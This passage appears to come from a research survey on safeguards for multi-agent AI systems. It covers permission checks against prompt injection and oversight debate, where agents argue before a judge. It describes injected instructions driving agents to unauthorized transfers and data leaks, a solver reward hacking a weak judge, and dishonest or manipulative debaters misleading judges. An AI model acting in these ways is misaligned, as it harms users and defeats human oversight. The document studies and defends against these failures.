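A safer system would list the actions permitted by the user's request before any agent opens a file, and have an ordinary program check each call against that list. The program would have blocked the transfer however many agents recommended it. For a factual question, the list would include no writes, so the orchestrator needs no write tools and can't leave stray files behind. The program should also check reads, since the transfer began with an unauthorized read. It has to run outside the orchestrator, because an attacker who controls the orchestrator could otherwise switch it off.

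Some evidence suggests that checks of this kind work. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) traces many failures in multi-agent systems to a lack of checks on what agents pass to each other. In a six-agent system, four changes to the architecture cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) provides a way to test such designs on workspace tasks like MADBench's. It divides the tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator.

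A list of permitted actions is easier to write for a benchmark than for real work. MADBench supplies one with every task, but a user who asks an assistant to pay whatever is due this month doesn't specify the amounts or recipients, so the agents take them from the documents they read. In such cases a person has to confirm the payment, and should see the original bill as well as the agents' summary.

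Permissions also don't stop an agent from misusing information it is allowed to see. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) found that planted instructions could make orchestrated agents leak sensitive data even when the database had access controls. They recommend monitoring the messages between agents and alerting a person to anything suspicious. They also warn against dismissing attacks with low success rates. If an attack works once in 500 requests and a company's 100 employees each make one exposed request a day, the company can expect one leak every five days.

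## Debate before a judge as a check on AI answers

Oversight debate, in which two agents argue opposing sides before a judge, is meant for answers and actions that a person can't check unaided.

### The argument from 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn winning strategies by playing it many times. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

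In one of their examples, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of the passport, but can follow each step once an agent raises it.

The argument holds only if the debaters have opposed goals, because otherwise a debater that notices a flaw may keep quiet about it. Lies must also be harder to defend than to expose, or the more persuasive debater will win whichever side it argues. Irving and colleagues call this claim about lies their central claim and leave it to experiments to settle. Finally, the judge must be able to follow the decisive step well enough to recognise a flaw when a debater exposes it.

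### What optimal play would achieve

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the problems in a class called P. If an agent supplies evidence x for H to check, the two can answer the larger class NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, Alice wins a question q only if

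there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

A debater needs a statement that survives her opponent's best reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice then divides her count for that half in the same way, and Bob again picks the part with the false count.

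| Range Bob challenges | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. With a million numbers, about 20 halvings are enough.

The theorem assumes optimal play and puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Bob must find the false half every time, which here means counting the primes himself. The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistake on the last step. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, not as a prediction about human judges and trained models.

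The theorem doesn't apply to agents that seek consensus. The words "for every y" describe an opponent who looks for the most damaging reply. If Bob wants to agree with Alice, he can accept her count of seven, and nobody examines 15. In Du and colleagues' procedure, no agent gains by exposing another's error, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the group to settle on the truth.

The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of them false, by revealing six pixels to a small image classifier. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, it picked the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time, but it was choosing between two digits instead of ten. When the classifier could name any of the ten digits, the honest program won 74.4% of the time. The programs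 also could only reveal real pixels, while debaters who use words can misdescribe almost anything.

### Debaters that have read a text the judge hasn't

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested the idea with language. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they hadn't read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with access to the story debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 150 words long, and a program marked quotations that matched the story exactly. In a baseline called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer and the judge could ask the model questions.

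| Judge's accuracy (%) | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one, and the judges became more accurate. By contrast, making a lone consultant more persuasive made the judges less accurate. These results support the central claim of Irving and colleagues, at least where the honest debater can quote a passage that settles the question.

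The consultancy baseline was weak because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three experiments with this rule, including the one by Khan and colleagues. In all three, judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate.

One of the three, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. On tasks with no text hidden from the judge, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier gain may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge facts about the story. When the judge already has all the facts, debate has to help by improving the judge's reasoning. Both studies used models that are now more than two years old, so their scores are mainly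 of historical interest.

### Later tests with stronger models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see both the problem and the proposed solution. A model stronger than the judge proposed a solution of its own choosing, and a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed with it. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples.

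| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. In the three pairings that scored higher, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B was 7.3 points.

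Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. The data fit this explanation, but with only five pairings it remains a hypothesis. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the long exchange that the 2018 theorem relies on wasn't needed here. A critic can show that a program is wrong by naming one input on which it fails, and can do so in its first statement.

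*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate for training, its original purpose. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a form of reward hacking, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed high much longer as training continued. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%.

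The first runs of this experiment count against the central claim. With no word limit, the critic learned to write increasingly long objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Since the solver was right on roughly two-thirds of the problems at the start, the critic must have beaten many correct solutions. Limiting critiques to 50–150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw.

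### How people judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of judges who heard a lone consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

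By design, about half the people started out mistaken, and the debate helped them. But the final figure is consistent with 53 right answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

Rhetoric also affects human verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between two models that accused different suspects in a detective story. In most versions, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers used only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so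 rhetoric that hasn't been selected this way would probably have less effect. The effects might also partly cancel if both sides used these styles. Even so, training on such verdicts would reward debaters for style as well as truth.

### Assigned sides, consensus and collaboration

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared debates with different goals on error detection. Two different models debated whether another model's response contained a mistake, such as an invented maths problem that broke one of its requirements. Models often miss different errors, so a judge that always sided with whichever debater was right would have reduced the number of errors by 18% to 77%, depending on the pair and the task.

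When the debaters had to defend opposite sides, they scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model alone in four of six pairs. They misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. When they sought consensus, their score was close to the average of the two models' scores, because the stronger one gave up correct judgments. Chen and colleagues call both failures "debate hacking".

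Their alternative tells debaters to supply missing evidence, concede good points and look for weaknesses in their own case. Debaters also state their confidence, and a program checks that their quotations match the source exactly. Only this version had a higher average score than the stronger single model, and Chen and colleagues report that it also beat self-consistency and voting with the same number of tokens. They attribute debate's reported underperformance to the usual protocols, which reward winning or agreeing instead of informing the judge.

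The scoring may have helped. Let P be the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and R the share of faulty responses that the system flags. The score is then

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

If half the responses are faulty, a judge that flags all of them gets an F2 score of 83%, higher than the 80% for a judge with 80% precision and 80% recall. A protocol can therefore raise its score by making the judge more likely to flag responses.

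Chen and colleagues also argue formally that if each debater's only goal is to win, there is an equilibrium in which their messages give the judge no information, so competition doesn't guarantee improvement. They prove that collaboration is at least as good. But their definitions use the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for collaborative debate, and assume that collaborators have the goal of informing the judge. Debate used for oversight has to work even with hostile debaters, and instructing a hostile debater to be helpful doesn't give it that goal. Checking quotations does constrain a hostile debater, but a real quotation may not support the debater's claim.

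### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can avoid being caught by hiding the flaw in its argument where nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals, and claims for each one that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, so he can only guess. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power.

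*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes an earlier protocol that gives the debater with the right answer the larger expected reward, even when that debater has limited computing power. The drawback is that debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge.

In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, so he no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice can say that an estimate is too high or too low, and she picks one subclaim to divide further. Her reward depends on how far off Bob's estimates are and on whether she gets the direction right. A person judges only the last and smallest claim.

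In the example, Bob can give each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor and still say that one of the ten must contain one. Alice doesn't know which interval it is either, so she will most likely pick one without a factor, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same inside that interval, his next estimates are off by about 0.01, so she gains very little.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion depends on ten steps all being true, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to 10%. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, because errors have to overturn a quarter of the supportive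 studies before the majority disappears.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on many steps. The protocol therefore rejects some right answers to avoid accepting wrong ones.

The guarantee may also be hard to use in training. An honest Alice is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the subdivision. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, when the final payoff ranges from −1 to 1. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem also assumes that the human judges the last claim correctly. In July 2026, a revised version corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

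### Social pressure in debates about safety

A judge can also be misled by who holds a view and how confidently they state it. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 questions for which the retrieved web pages contained both safe and hazardous advice. Agents discussed the pages, then an arbiter agent read the pages and the discussion and decided. The researchers kept the questions and pages fixed and varied how many agents supported the hazardous advice, their status and how confident they sounded.

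The four models, which included the older gpt-4o, reliably rejected the hazardous advice when working alone. After a debate, the share of cases in which the arbiter adopted that advice rose from 0% to as much as 100% under the worst conditions. The arbiter could read the safe advice throughout, so it had the information it needed to reject the group's recommendation. Mao and colleagues had instructed some agents to argue for the hazardous side, so the result doesn't show how often a group would favor it without such instructions.

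Their safeguard has the arbiter decide from the pages alone before it reads the debate. The transcript omits names, titles and expressions of confidence, and the arbiter may change its decision only if the debate reveals safe evidence it had overlooked. This kept adoption of hazardous advice at or below 2% in every condition. But the models had already rejected that advice when working alone, so almost any rule that held the arbiter to its first decision would have done well. A harder test would start with an arbiter whose first decision is wrong and measure whether the debate can correct it.

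### Which errors a judge, a vote and a consensus let through

Suppose one of three agents notices a real mistake in an answer that the other two accept. A majority vote approves the answer two to one. If the agents must reach a consensus and the dissenter gives way, they also approve it, and the final answer shows no sign of the objection. A judge can uphold the objection, but only if it recognises that the objection is right. If the objection is false, a majority vote keeps the correct answer, while a judge may reject that answer because the objection sounds convincing.

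| Rule | Errors it tends to let through | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Mistakes that most agents share | In the debates of He and colleagues, the lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of two-to-one splits |
| Consensus | Mistakes that an agent noticed but stopped disputing | Stronger models gave up correct judgments in the tests of Chen and colleagues |
| Judge | Persuasive falsehoods, and flaws that no debater can locate | Long critiques won almost every debate in the first runs of Kenton and colleagues |

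A judge can also be sycophantic, and when there is only one judge, its weaknesses affect every verdict. Several judges might compensate for one another, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried with human judges. None of their methods for combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy.

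Letting the judges confer can bring back the weakness of consensus, because they can then talk a correct colleague out of a verdict. In panels of similar AI judges, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than wrong minorities adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.
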